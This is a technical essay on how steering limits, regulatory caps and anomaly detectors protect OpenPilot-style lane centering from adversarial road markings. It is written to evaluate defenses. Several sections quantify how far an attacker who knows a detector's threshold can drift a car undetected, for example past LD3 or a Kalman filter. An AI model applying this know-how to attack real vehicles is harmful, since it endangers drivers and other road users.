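An approval authority checks a design before sale, but on the road only components in the car can stop an excessive steering command. In OpenPilot, the driving network and the planner run on the main device, and comma.ai gives no safety guarantee for either. A separate microcontroller, the panda, sits between this device and the car and runs a small program that blocks steering commands outside fixed limits. The car's electric power steering then applies its own limits.

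The form of the limit depends on the type of steering command the car accepts. Many cars accept a torque, so the panda limits how large the torque is, how fast it rises, and how strongly it may oppose the driver. OpenPilot's control code for Toyotas, in a version covering models up to 2024, takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to build up to full torque. Some newer Toyotas accept a steering angle instead, and Fords accept a curvature.

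The power steering's own limits matter because its motor, at around one horsepower, can overpower a driver. Driver-assistance commands have a torque limit that usually depends on speed, while automatic parking commands allow much more torque. When comma.ai tried parking commands at speed in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, the developer thought the car was about to flip. OpenPilot therefore uses only the driver-assistance commands. Power steering also has to meet ASIL-D, the strictest safety level for car electronics, which the panda does not.

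comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* gives the intended result. The car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely, and its limits follow ISO 11270. At those limits, the page says, the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move 1 m sideways.

That guarantee is weak against adversarial road markings, because a 1 m deviation puts a centered car over the line even in a highway lane. The 0.9 seconds is also shorter than the 1.2 to 2.5 seconds researchers allow for a driver to react.

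### The rate limit and the dirty road patch

In the version of OpenPilot that Sato and colleagues attacked, the steering wheel could turn by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. If a single false frame made the controller command a 90° turn, the wheel would turn only 1.25° in the 50 milliseconds before the next frame, and at 45 mph (20 m/s) the car would move at most 0.3 mm sideways.

The formula above gives a similar result. At 45 mph, an angle of 1.25° produces a lateral acceleration of 0.22 m/s², which moves the car 0.27 mm in 50 milliseconds. This assumes the steering is at the full angle from the start, so the real movement would be smaller. If the next frame is correct and the steering immediately turns back, the car drifts sideways at about 1 cm per second, which the controller can easily correct.

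The limit is therefore an excellent defense against isolated errors, such as a flash of glare or a marking that fools the network from only one distance. It is much weaker against an error that persists. If the steering turns at a constant rate from straight ahead, the jerk is constant and the car moves

y = jt³ / 6

in time t. Twenty false frames in a row therefore move the car 8,000 times as far as one.

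At a highway speed of 29 m/s, the steering limit of 25° per second allows a lateral jerk of about 9 m/s³, again ignoring tire slip. The car then reaches the lane line in 0.79 seconds, or 16 frames. On a local road at 45 mph, it takes 0.73 seconds. Dirty road patch attacks took 0.9 seconds on average, so the steering limit probably accounts for most of that time, and a stronger patch could hardly have been faster.

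By the end of those 0.79 seconds, the lateral acceleration would be about 7 m/s², more than twice the 3 m/s² in the regulations. Capping it at 3 m/s² would delay the car's arrival at the line only to 0.86 seconds, because the cap makes little difference until the car has built up sideways speed.

Sato and colleagues accounted for the steering limit when they optimized their patches, so their success rate of 97.5% or more applies to an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it. In the Camry test, the false path also passed through OpenPilot's later steps, which did not prevent the collisions.

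### Time to leave the lane at the legal limits

The regulations allow an attack to work almost as fast. Suppose a car is driving along the center of a straight highway lane when a false lane makes it steer as hard as 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ allow. If the jerk never exceeds 5 m/s³ at any instant, the motion has two phases:

1. The acceleration takes 3/5 = 0.6 seconds to reach its cap. In that time, the car moves 5 × 0.6³/6 = 0.18 m and reaches a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s.
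2. From then on, the acceleration stays at 3 m/s². After a further time s, the car has moved 0.18 + 0.9s + 1.5s² meters in total.

The total is 0.735 m when s is 0.38 seconds, so the car reaches the lane line after 0.98 seconds. After 2.5 seconds it has moved 7.3 m sideways, the width of two highway lanes.

A driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds does better but is still too late. By then the car has moved 1.26 m sideways and has a lateral speed of 2.7 m/s. Even if the driver could instantly steer back at 3 m/s², the car would move another 1.2 m before it stopped moving sideways.

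The legal limits are also looser than this calculation assumes, because they apply to the average jerk over half a second. An instant jump in acceleration from 0 to 2.5 m/s² complies, because its average jerk over that period is exactly 5 m/s³. If the acceleration then rises to 3 m/s² half a second later, the car reaches the lane line in 0.76 seconds and is 8.8 m off course after 2.5 seconds. Real steering can't produce an instant jump, so a real car should take between 0.76 and 0.98 seconds to reach the line.

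The same looser reading gives 0.88 seconds for a deviation of 1 m, and the stricter one gives 1.10 seconds, so OpenPilot's figure of 0.9 seconds probably comes from the looser reading.

### Why the caps can't be much lower

A lower cap on lateral acceleration would limit how sharply adversarial markings can make a car turn, but it would also limit the car's ability to follow real bends. The table shows both effects, with jerk never above 5 m/s³.

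| Cap on lateral acceleration | Time to the line of a 3.6 m highway lane | Time to the line of a 2.7 m local lane | Radius of the sharpest bend the car can follow at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.98 s | 0.70 s | 300 m |
| 2 m/s² | 1.05 s | 0.72 s | 450 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 0.85 s | 900 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 s | 1.1 s | 1,800 m |
| 0.24 m/s² | 2.5 s | 1.6 s | 3,800 m |

Lowering the cap to 2 m/s² would hardly limit normal highway driving, because the sharpest bend California permits at 70 mph, with a radius of 497 m, requires only 1.8 m/s² at 30 m/s. But the lower cap would gain only 0.07 seconds.

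To keep the car in a highway lane for the full 2.5 seconds, the cap would have to be about 0.24 m/s², the acceleration of the gentlest dangerous bend. A gentle highway bend with a radius of 1,000 m needs almost four times as much, 0.9 m/s² at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Regulation 171 requires systems to be able to adapt their speed to the road's curvature, but with this cap the car would have to slow to 56 km/h for the bend, which is dangerous in fast traffic. On a local road with 2.7 m lanes, the cap would have to be 0.09 m/s², and the car could hardly take any bends.

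Regulation 79 rules out such a low cap at highway speed. The manufacturer has to declare a maximum lateral acceleration of at least 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h, and at least 0.5 m/s² between 60 and 100 km/h. At these minimums, a car would reach the line of a highway lane in 1.4 and 1.8 seconds, respectively. The rule makes sense for ordinary driving, since a system that can't steer through bends is of little use, but it prevents manufacturers from meeting the 2.5-second target with a fixed cap alone.

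A slower steering rate has the same drawback. The time to reach the line varies inversely with the cube root of the jerk, so halving the rate makes an attack take only 26% longer. To lengthen the attack from 0.79 to 2.5 seconds, OpenPilot's old limit would have to fall from 25° per second to about 0.8°. If a bend with a 1,000 m radius then began without a transition, the car would turn in too slowly and leave its lane on the outside after 1.4 seconds. Starting to steer before the bend would help, but the car would first have to cut across the lane.

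### Limits that depend on speed

The same steering angle produces nine times as much lateral acceleration at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s. A cap of 3 m/s² corresponds to a steering wheel angle of about 70° at 10 m/s and 8° at 30 m/s. A single angle limit for all speeds would therefore either prevent the car from turning at low speed or allow far too much lateral acceleration on a highway.

Limits on the steering rate have the same problem. The developers' estimates in OpenPilot's code for newer Toyotas indicate that steering at 7.5° per second gives a jerk of about 2 m/s³ at 75 mph (33.5 m/s). By the same conversion, the 25° per second in the dirty road patch study would give 6.7 m/s³ at that speed. If sustained for half a second, this would exceed the limit on average jerk over that period, but the same steering rate is within the limit at 45 mph.

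The Toyota code allows the steering angle to change by up to 15° per second at 5 m/s and reduces this limit to 7.5° per second at 25 m/s and above. The lower rate increases the time a car takes to leave its lane. With a jerk of 2 m/s³, a car takes 1.3 seconds to reach the line of a highway lane, a third longer than with the 5 m/s³ in the regulations.

At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the car would take 2.9 seconds to reach the line, even with the steering turning at 15° per second. This is one of the few cases in which a steering limit gives the driver the full 2.5 seconds, mostly because the car is moving slowly. In a narrow local lane, the car would still reach the line in 2.1 seconds.

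A speed-dependent limit works only if the speed reading is correct. The developers estimate that jerk could reach about 4 m/s³ if the Toyota code applied its low-speed limit at 75 mph, although the power steering's own limits are lower. OpenPilot's safety tests for Fords include a maximum difference of 2 m/s between two speed readings from the car. A road marking can't falsify the speed reading, so this weakness matters mainly when a sensor fails or an attacker has access to the car's internal network.

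### Limits relative to the expected curvature

Most of the lateral acceleration that a car needs on a highway comes from the road's curvature. If the software knows the expected curvature κ from a source other than the camera, such as a lane-level map, it can limit only the difference:

|a − v²κ| ≤ m

The margin m can be much smaller than a fixed cap. With m = 0.24 m/s², a car on a 1,000 m bend at 30 m/s could use lateral accelerations between 0.66 and 1.14 m/s². It could follow the bend, but a false lane could not take it from the lane center to the line in less than 2.5 seconds.

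A relative limit also protects against steering too little. If a marking makes a 1,000 m bend look straight, the car drives straight and leaves its lane on the outside in 1.3 seconds. Driving straight doesn't exceed any fixed cap, but a relative limit would force the car to keep turning.

Regulation 79 already contains a limit of this kind, although for another purpose. During an automated lane change, the system may add at most 1 m/s² to the lateral acceleration that the lane's curvature requires. A lane-centering system with the same margin would reach the lane line on a highway in 1.3 seconds, so the margin would have to be about a quarter as large to give the driver time to react.

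Such a narrow margin requires accurate curvature data. At 30 m/s, bends with radii of 1,000 m and 790 m differ by only 0.24 m/s² in lateral acceleration. If the expected curvature is wrong by that much in the attacker's favor, the car can accelerate sideways relative to the road at 0.48 m/s² and reach the lane line in 1.8 seconds. If it is wrong by that much in the other direction, the car can barely follow the real bend and has no margin left for corrections.

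Ordinary driving also needs some of the margin. At a lateral acceleration of 0.24 m/s², returning to the center from 30 cm away takes at least 2.2 seconds, since the car has to speed up sideways and then slow down. Swerving 1 m around an obstacle takes at least 4.1 seconds, during which the car travels more than 120 m. The software could allow a wider margin when radar detects an obstacle or the driver signals a lane change. At roadworks, where the map is often out of date, the software would probably have to slow the car down or hand over control.

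The software could also limit the sideways distance directly. Regulation 79 does this for emergency steering, which may move the car at most 0.75 m toward a side with no lane marking. This is practical for a single short maneuver with a clear starting point. Lane centering steers continuously, so the software would have to measure the car's distance from the real lane, which it can't do with a camera that detects a false one.

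### Letting the driver overpower the steering

A torque limit can also ensure that the driver can overpower the system. Under Regulation 79, a force of 50 N on the steering wheel must be enough to override lane centering, which is a torque of 9.5 N·m on a wheel 38 cm across. In 2018, comma.ai set itself the stricter requirement that less than 3 N·m of extra torque should be enough to correct OpenPilot.

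Low torque helps most when the driver is already holding the wheel. The driver can feel the wheel start to turn and may resist before seeing that anything is wrong, so the effective reaction time could be much shorter than 2.5 seconds. A driver with both hands off the wheel first has to notice the error and take hold, and low torque doesn't shorten that delay.

Regulation 79 doesn't ensure that the driver's hands are on the wheel when an attack begins. The system must show a warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and sound one after at most 30. It may then keep steering for up to another 30 seconds before switching off. An entire dirty road patch attack can therefore happen before the first warning.

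Hands-free systems lose even more of this protection. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an amendment, since adopted, that allows systems under Regulation 171 to omit requests to hold the wheel. Cameras can check that the driver is watching the road, but a driver who sees the car drift still has to reach for the wheel. At the legal limits, each half second after the first 1.5 seconds adds at least 2 m of lateral deviation.

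## Attackers who adapt to the defense and drift slowly

Steering limits hold whether or not the attacker knows about them. Most other defenses have to recognize an attack, and attackers who know how they do it can get past them in two ways. They can optimize the marking to fool both the lane detection network and the attack detector, or they can keep the residual below the detector's alarm threshold and move the car as far as that allows.

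### What a fair test needs

A defense can look strong when the attack used to test it is weak, as research on image classifiers shows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a machine-learning conference. Seven mainly disrupted the gradient that attackers use to design their changes to an image, and left the classifier about as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues bypassed six of the seven completely and one partly.

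Their main technique, replacing any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, resembles the adaptive attack on local gradient smoothing. One of the nine defenses was a set of five image filters that included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, two filters that also failed to protect OpenPilot. The strongest of the five had kept a classifier's accuracy above 60% under attack, but the new attack reduced it to zero.

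Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test attack is too weak. One is that an attack using the network's weights does worse than one made without them. Sato and Chen's attack on PolyLaneNet shows this sign, because patches made for another network worked better. The two-stage attack on the lane verification network looks weak too, since repeating it made it less effective.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still bypassed all thirteen defenses they examined, usually with simpler attacks than those in the original evaluations. They recommend attacking the whole defense at once where possible, and checking that the quantity the attack maximizes corresponds to success. They also warn that no standard attack works on every defense, so running an existing "adaptive"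 attack against a new defense proves little.

For a lane defense that raises alarms, these standards lead to a problem of this form:

max_{δ ∈ S} E_c [ D(δ, c) ]  subject to  g(δ, c) ≤ τ

Here δ is the marking, and S is the set of markings that someone could print or paint on a road. The driving conditions c include the light, the speed and the car's starting position. D is the lateral deviation in a closed-loop test, g is the detector's highest score during the drive, and τ is the detector's alarm threshold. The tester should set τ using separate harmless drives and report the false alarm rate.

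Measuring D in closed-loop driving and averaging over c rule out attacks that work only on a single image. Most tests of lane defenses, including those in *Securing the Lane*, are run only in simulation, but *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

None of the main detection tests on lane centering meets all these requirements.

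| Defense | Attack designed against it | Closed-loop test | Real marking on a road | False alarms in harmless driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane verification network | yes, in two separate stages | no | no | about 5% of real lines |
| Planning under uncertainty | no | yes, in simulation | no | not reported |
| LaneGuard | no | yes, in simulation | no | 12% of frames |
| LD3, against a road patch | no | no | no | none on the recorded drives |

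Newer work has similar gaps. *AD²* (2026) tests a detector for attacks that disturb a driving network's camera signal. The test is closed-loop, which the paper says is still rare in this field, but the attackers did not know about the detector. The paper argues that adapting to it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce because of interference. That argument does not apply to a printed patch, which the attacker can refine on a computer for as long as necessary.

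### The largest deviation a threshold can hide

An attacker who stays below the detector's threshold can mostly use simple arithmetic to work out how far the car can be moved, without solving a difficult optimization problem.

Let y be the car's true lateral offset. The camera reports an offset c, and an independent reference, such as a lane-level map, reports y + e, where e is the reference's error. The software raises an alarm if

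|y + e − c| > τ

A lane-centering system steers until the car's offset from the center, as measured by the camera, is c = 0. The attack then goes undetected as long as |y + e| ≤ τ. If the reference is exact (e = 0), the largest undetected deviation is τ. If the reference error favors the attacker, it is τ + |e|.

The threshold can't be arbitrarily small, because the camera and the reference disagree even when there is no attack. If this disagreement reaches E, the detector needs a threshold of at least E to avoid false alarms. The attacker can then always move the car by E, and by up to 2E when the reference is least accurate.

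Sato, Wang and colleagues give the accuracy of phone-grade satellite positioning as 4.9 m. That is 6.7 times the 0.735 m margin in a highway lane and 17 times the 0.285 m margin on a narrow local road. With a threshold that large, a car could move into the next lane without triggering an alarm.

LD3's harmless disagreement of up to 0.6 m is 82% of the highway margin, so an undetected attacker could bring the car within 14 cm of the lane line. On the local road, 0.6 m is more than twice the margin. The harmless disagreement would have to stay below about 14 cm to protect cars on both kinds of road even when the reference errs in the attacker's favor.

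LD3's CUSUM detector changes this calculation only slightly, because a steady residual just below the allowance b never raises an alarm. The attacker can also exceed b by a total of τ, the alarm threshold, but only once. With LD3's settings (b = 0.6 m and τ = 0.1 m), that allows a residual of 0.7 m for one check or 0.61 m for ten checks (half a second). After that, the residual has to stay at or below 0.6 m.

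A CUSUM detector's allowance can be lower than a fixed threshold because it only has to exceed the average harmless residual, while the threshold has to exceed nearly the largest one. LD3 sets its allowance b to the largest observed value, which gives up most of this advantage but makes the detector react quickly.

Suppose LD3 used b = 0.35 m instead, and the worst harmless error is 0.55 m for two seconds. At 20 checks a second, this error adds 40 × 0.20 = 8 m to the sum, so τ has to be 8 m. A steady residual of 0.59 m, which LD3's actual settings would never detect, would then raise an alarm after 1.7 seconds. But a residual of 0.735 m, which the actual settings detect immediately, would take about a second to detect. Running both versions side by side would detect large errors quickly and limit lasting ones to 0.35 m. That would keep the car inside a highway lane, but not inside a 2.7 m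 local lane.

### LD3 against an idealized stealthy attacker

The extended version of *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* calculates how far an undetected attacker could move a car protected by LD3. The attacker falsifies the car's estimated position, and the camera serves as the reference. The calculation adds the camera's normal errors from four recorded drives to the 0.7 m that CUSUM permits for a single check. Nobody ran the attack on a road or in a simulator.

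They gave the attacker abilities they call very unrealistic. The attacker knows LD3's settings and knows where on the road the camera's lane estimate will be wrong and by how much. The attacker can also change the estimated position instantly and precisely, whereas real GPS spoofing is much cruder.

| Recorded drive | No camera error | Average camera error | Error three standard deviations above average |
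|---|---|---|---|
| Local road, first drive | 0.70 m | 0.82 m | 1.06 m |
| Local road, second drive | 0.70 m | 0.84 m | 1.14 m |
| Highway, first drive | 0.70 m | 0.99 m | 1.29 m |
| Highway, second drive | 0.70 m | 0.90 m | 1.23 m |

Every value in the table is below 1.3 m, the deviation at which LD3's designers count an attack on a local road as successful, so they conclude that LD3 limits stealthy attacks effectively. This is correct by their measure, and without LD3 the position error could grow to several meters. But they also state that a car touches the lane line at about 0.7 m, so at every value in the table the car is on or over the line and LD3 raises no alarm.

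The largest errors may also be more common than they seem. The designers give these errors a probability of 0.3%, which at 20 checks a second averages one every 17 seconds. But the errors probably come in runs with longer gaps between them, and an attacker who can't predict the errors would struggle to use them.

The same reasoning can be extended to false road markings, although the designers did not do this. Suppose a lane-centering car steers by its camera and uses LD3's comparison as a check. The reference is now the map-based position, which is accurate to about 5 cm in Apollo. An attacker could then sustain a deviation of about 0.65 m without detection. This is well below the highway values in the table because the attacker no longer benefits from the camera's normal errors. The car would stay just inside a highway lane but not inside a narrow local one.

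A more accurate map would hardly reduce this figure, because the threshold mainly has to allow for the camera's harmless errors. Better lane detection in ordinary driving would do more to limit a hidden attacker.

### Hidden attacks on water plants and cars

Engineers who protect industrial plants have studied this problem for longer. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that a detector's detection rate is zero by definition against an attacker who always stays below its threshold, so the rate is useless for comparing detectors. They propose measuring how far an undetected attacker can move the system per unit of time, and plotting this against the average time between false alarms.

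In their experiments on a room-sized water treatment plant, a simple model of the water's acidity, combined with CUSUM, detected every attack they first tried on the acidity sensor and pump. They then designed attacks to stay just below the detection threshold. Against a more detailed version of that model, an attacker could make the water acidic enough to damage the plant in less than three minutes. The best model they tested extended that time to more than five minutes but could not prevent the attack.

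CUSUM consistently did better than a fixed threshold at the same rate of false alarms. In a water tank test, it raised one false alarm every 170 minutes and still kept hidden attacks from causing an overflow. A fixed threshold prevented the overflow only when it was set so low that false alarms were very frequent. With models that used two related signals, an attacker could also do less undetected than with models of one signal, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

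For lane centering, a comparable figure would be the largest undetected lateral deviation within 2.5 seconds, reported with the number of hours between false alarms. None of the lane defenses has such a figure.

Two studies from 2026 apply stealthy attacks to cars, and both assume an attacker who can alter messages on the car's internal network. This is far more control than a road marking gives. In a lane-keeping simulation, the attack in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) moved the car 1.25 m from its commanded path, when 0.9 m was enough to leave the lane. Seven monitors, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of samples in normal driving, raised alarms on at most 2.4% of samples during the attack.

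The simulation took 1,000 samples a second, so the 1% setting allows an average of ten alarms a second in harmless driving. That is far too many for a real car, and even then the attack barely stood out. A monitor that counted alarms might have done better, since an alarm rate of 2.4% over the 9.6 seconds of the attack gives about 230 alarms, compared with 96 at the normal rate. But the car was making a lane change that was not in the monitors' training data, and this alone may have caused some of the extra alarms.

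The simulated movement is less convincing. The car was outside its lane for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds, so it left within about 0.4 seconds. That requires a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² relative to the commanded path, which suggests the simulation had no realistic steering limit. The result is better evidence of how much error the monitors fail to detect than of how fast a car would leave its lane.

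Ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, reached 2.51 m in simulation without triggering five intrusion detectors. They also prove that if a monitor compares each measurement with a prediction based on earlier measurements, a small constant residual can produce an error that keeps growing, which is why a threshold on the residual sometimes doesn't limit the error. This applies to any quantity that accumulates over time, including a car's sideways position.

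A Kalman filter that tracks the lane can miss a slow drift. With the settings used earlier, the filter rejects residuals above 15 cm and adds 36% of every accepted residual to its estimate. A constant residual of 1.5 cm, a tenth of the limit, moves the estimate by 0.54 cm per frame, or 11 cm per second. The filter accepts this residual in every frame, and the car reaches the line of a highway lane after 6.8 seconds. Only an independent measurement of the car's position on the road bounds the total error.

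The more slowly an attacker makes a car drift, the longer the false road markings have to be. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 200 m in 6.8 seconds, and the false lane has to continue for that whole distance. A printed patch that long would be hard to lay unnoticed. A long painted line would be easier, and on a narrow local road the same drift takes only 2.6 seconds, or 32 m at 12 m/s.

### Whether the driver can react in time

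Sato, Wang and colleagues argue that hidden attacks leave the driver time to take over. Their argument fails for sharp false bends, but it is more reasonable for a drift that lasts several seconds.

Even then, the driver's reaction time starts only when the driver notices the drift, and a hidden attack by definition triggers no warning. If the driver notices when the car is 0.4 m off center and drifting at 11 cm per second, the car will reach the line of a highway lane in about three seconds, barely more than the 2.5 seconds a driver is assumed to need. On a local road with 2.7 m lanes, the car would already have crossed the line.

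No study seems to have measured how quickly hands-free drivers, who can't feel the wheel turn, notice such a drift. The closest evidence is discouraging. In the simulator study mentioned earlier, many drivers failed to avoid a crash about six seconds after Autopilot stopped working. Autopilot's failure may have been more noticeable than a slow drift, although the situation also differed in other ways.

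### Combining several checks

If one check leaves the attacker too much room, adding others may not help much. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier research in which combined defenses were usually not much stronger than the best one among them. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defenses often depend on one or two parts, and that breaking those parts is enough to defeat the whole defense.

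Checks on physical measurements can do better, but only if they measure what the attacker wants to change. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on data from an industrial hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. It flagged 82.8% of random errors in a single channel. They also considered attackers who control one to four channels and want to falsify a particular result, such as the condition of a pump. In 64.7% of these cases, the attacker could make small harmful changes that the detector could hardly detect.

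They also prove that, for small changes, adding an independent check never gives the attacker more room, though it may not reduce it. In a second dataset, on crop yields, six of the 31 possible combinations of compromised sources had a harmful blind spot. A direct check on the fertilizer figures reduced this to two, and a further check on the planted area removed both.

The gentle false bends described earlier are a blind spot of this kind. If a marking bends both lane lines equally, with a radius of 3,800 m, the lane keeps its width, the lines stay parallel, the curvature is legal, and the gap area is less than a twentieth of LaneGuard's threshold. If a car ran all four checks and each raised one false alarm an hour, the driver would get up to four false alarms an hour, and the checks would still miss this attack.

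Checks that measure the car's sideways position reduce the deviation an attacker can cause without being detected. Suppose the software compares the camera with a map, a curb measured by lidar and a guardrail measured by radar. Each reference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the camera's normal error has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The table compares different alarm rules, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The last column gives the deviation that a single round of comparisons detects half the time.

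| Alarm rule | Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 harmless rounds | Deviation detected half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 0.67 m | 2.7 | 0.67 m |
| Any of three references | 0.67 m | up to 8.1 | 0.51 m |
| Any of three, with a higher threshold | 0.74 m | up to 2.7 | 0.58 m |
| Average of three references | 0.46 m | 2.7 | 0.46 m |

Adding two references and raising an alarm whenever any of the three disagrees helps, but it can cause up to three times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold to compensate shrinks the improvement to 9 cm. Averaging the references works better because their errors partly cancel out. It reduces the drift an attacker can cause without being detected by almost a third and adds no false alarms.

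Even with unlimited references, the threshold for the average could not fall below 0.30 m, because the camera's own normal error remains. That is still more than the 0.285 m margin in a narrow local lane. Averaging also helps less if the references share errors, for example because the lidar measurement and the map-based position both depend on the same sensor.

Averaging can fail if the attacker corrupts one of the references as well as the camera. If the car is 1 m off center and two references are correct, a third that is wrong by 3 m in the opposite direction brings the average back to zero. The two correct references would still expose the attack under the rule that any disagreement raises an alarm. A designer could use the average to catch small deviations and keep a separate, higher threshold for each reference, though this would cause a few more false alarms.
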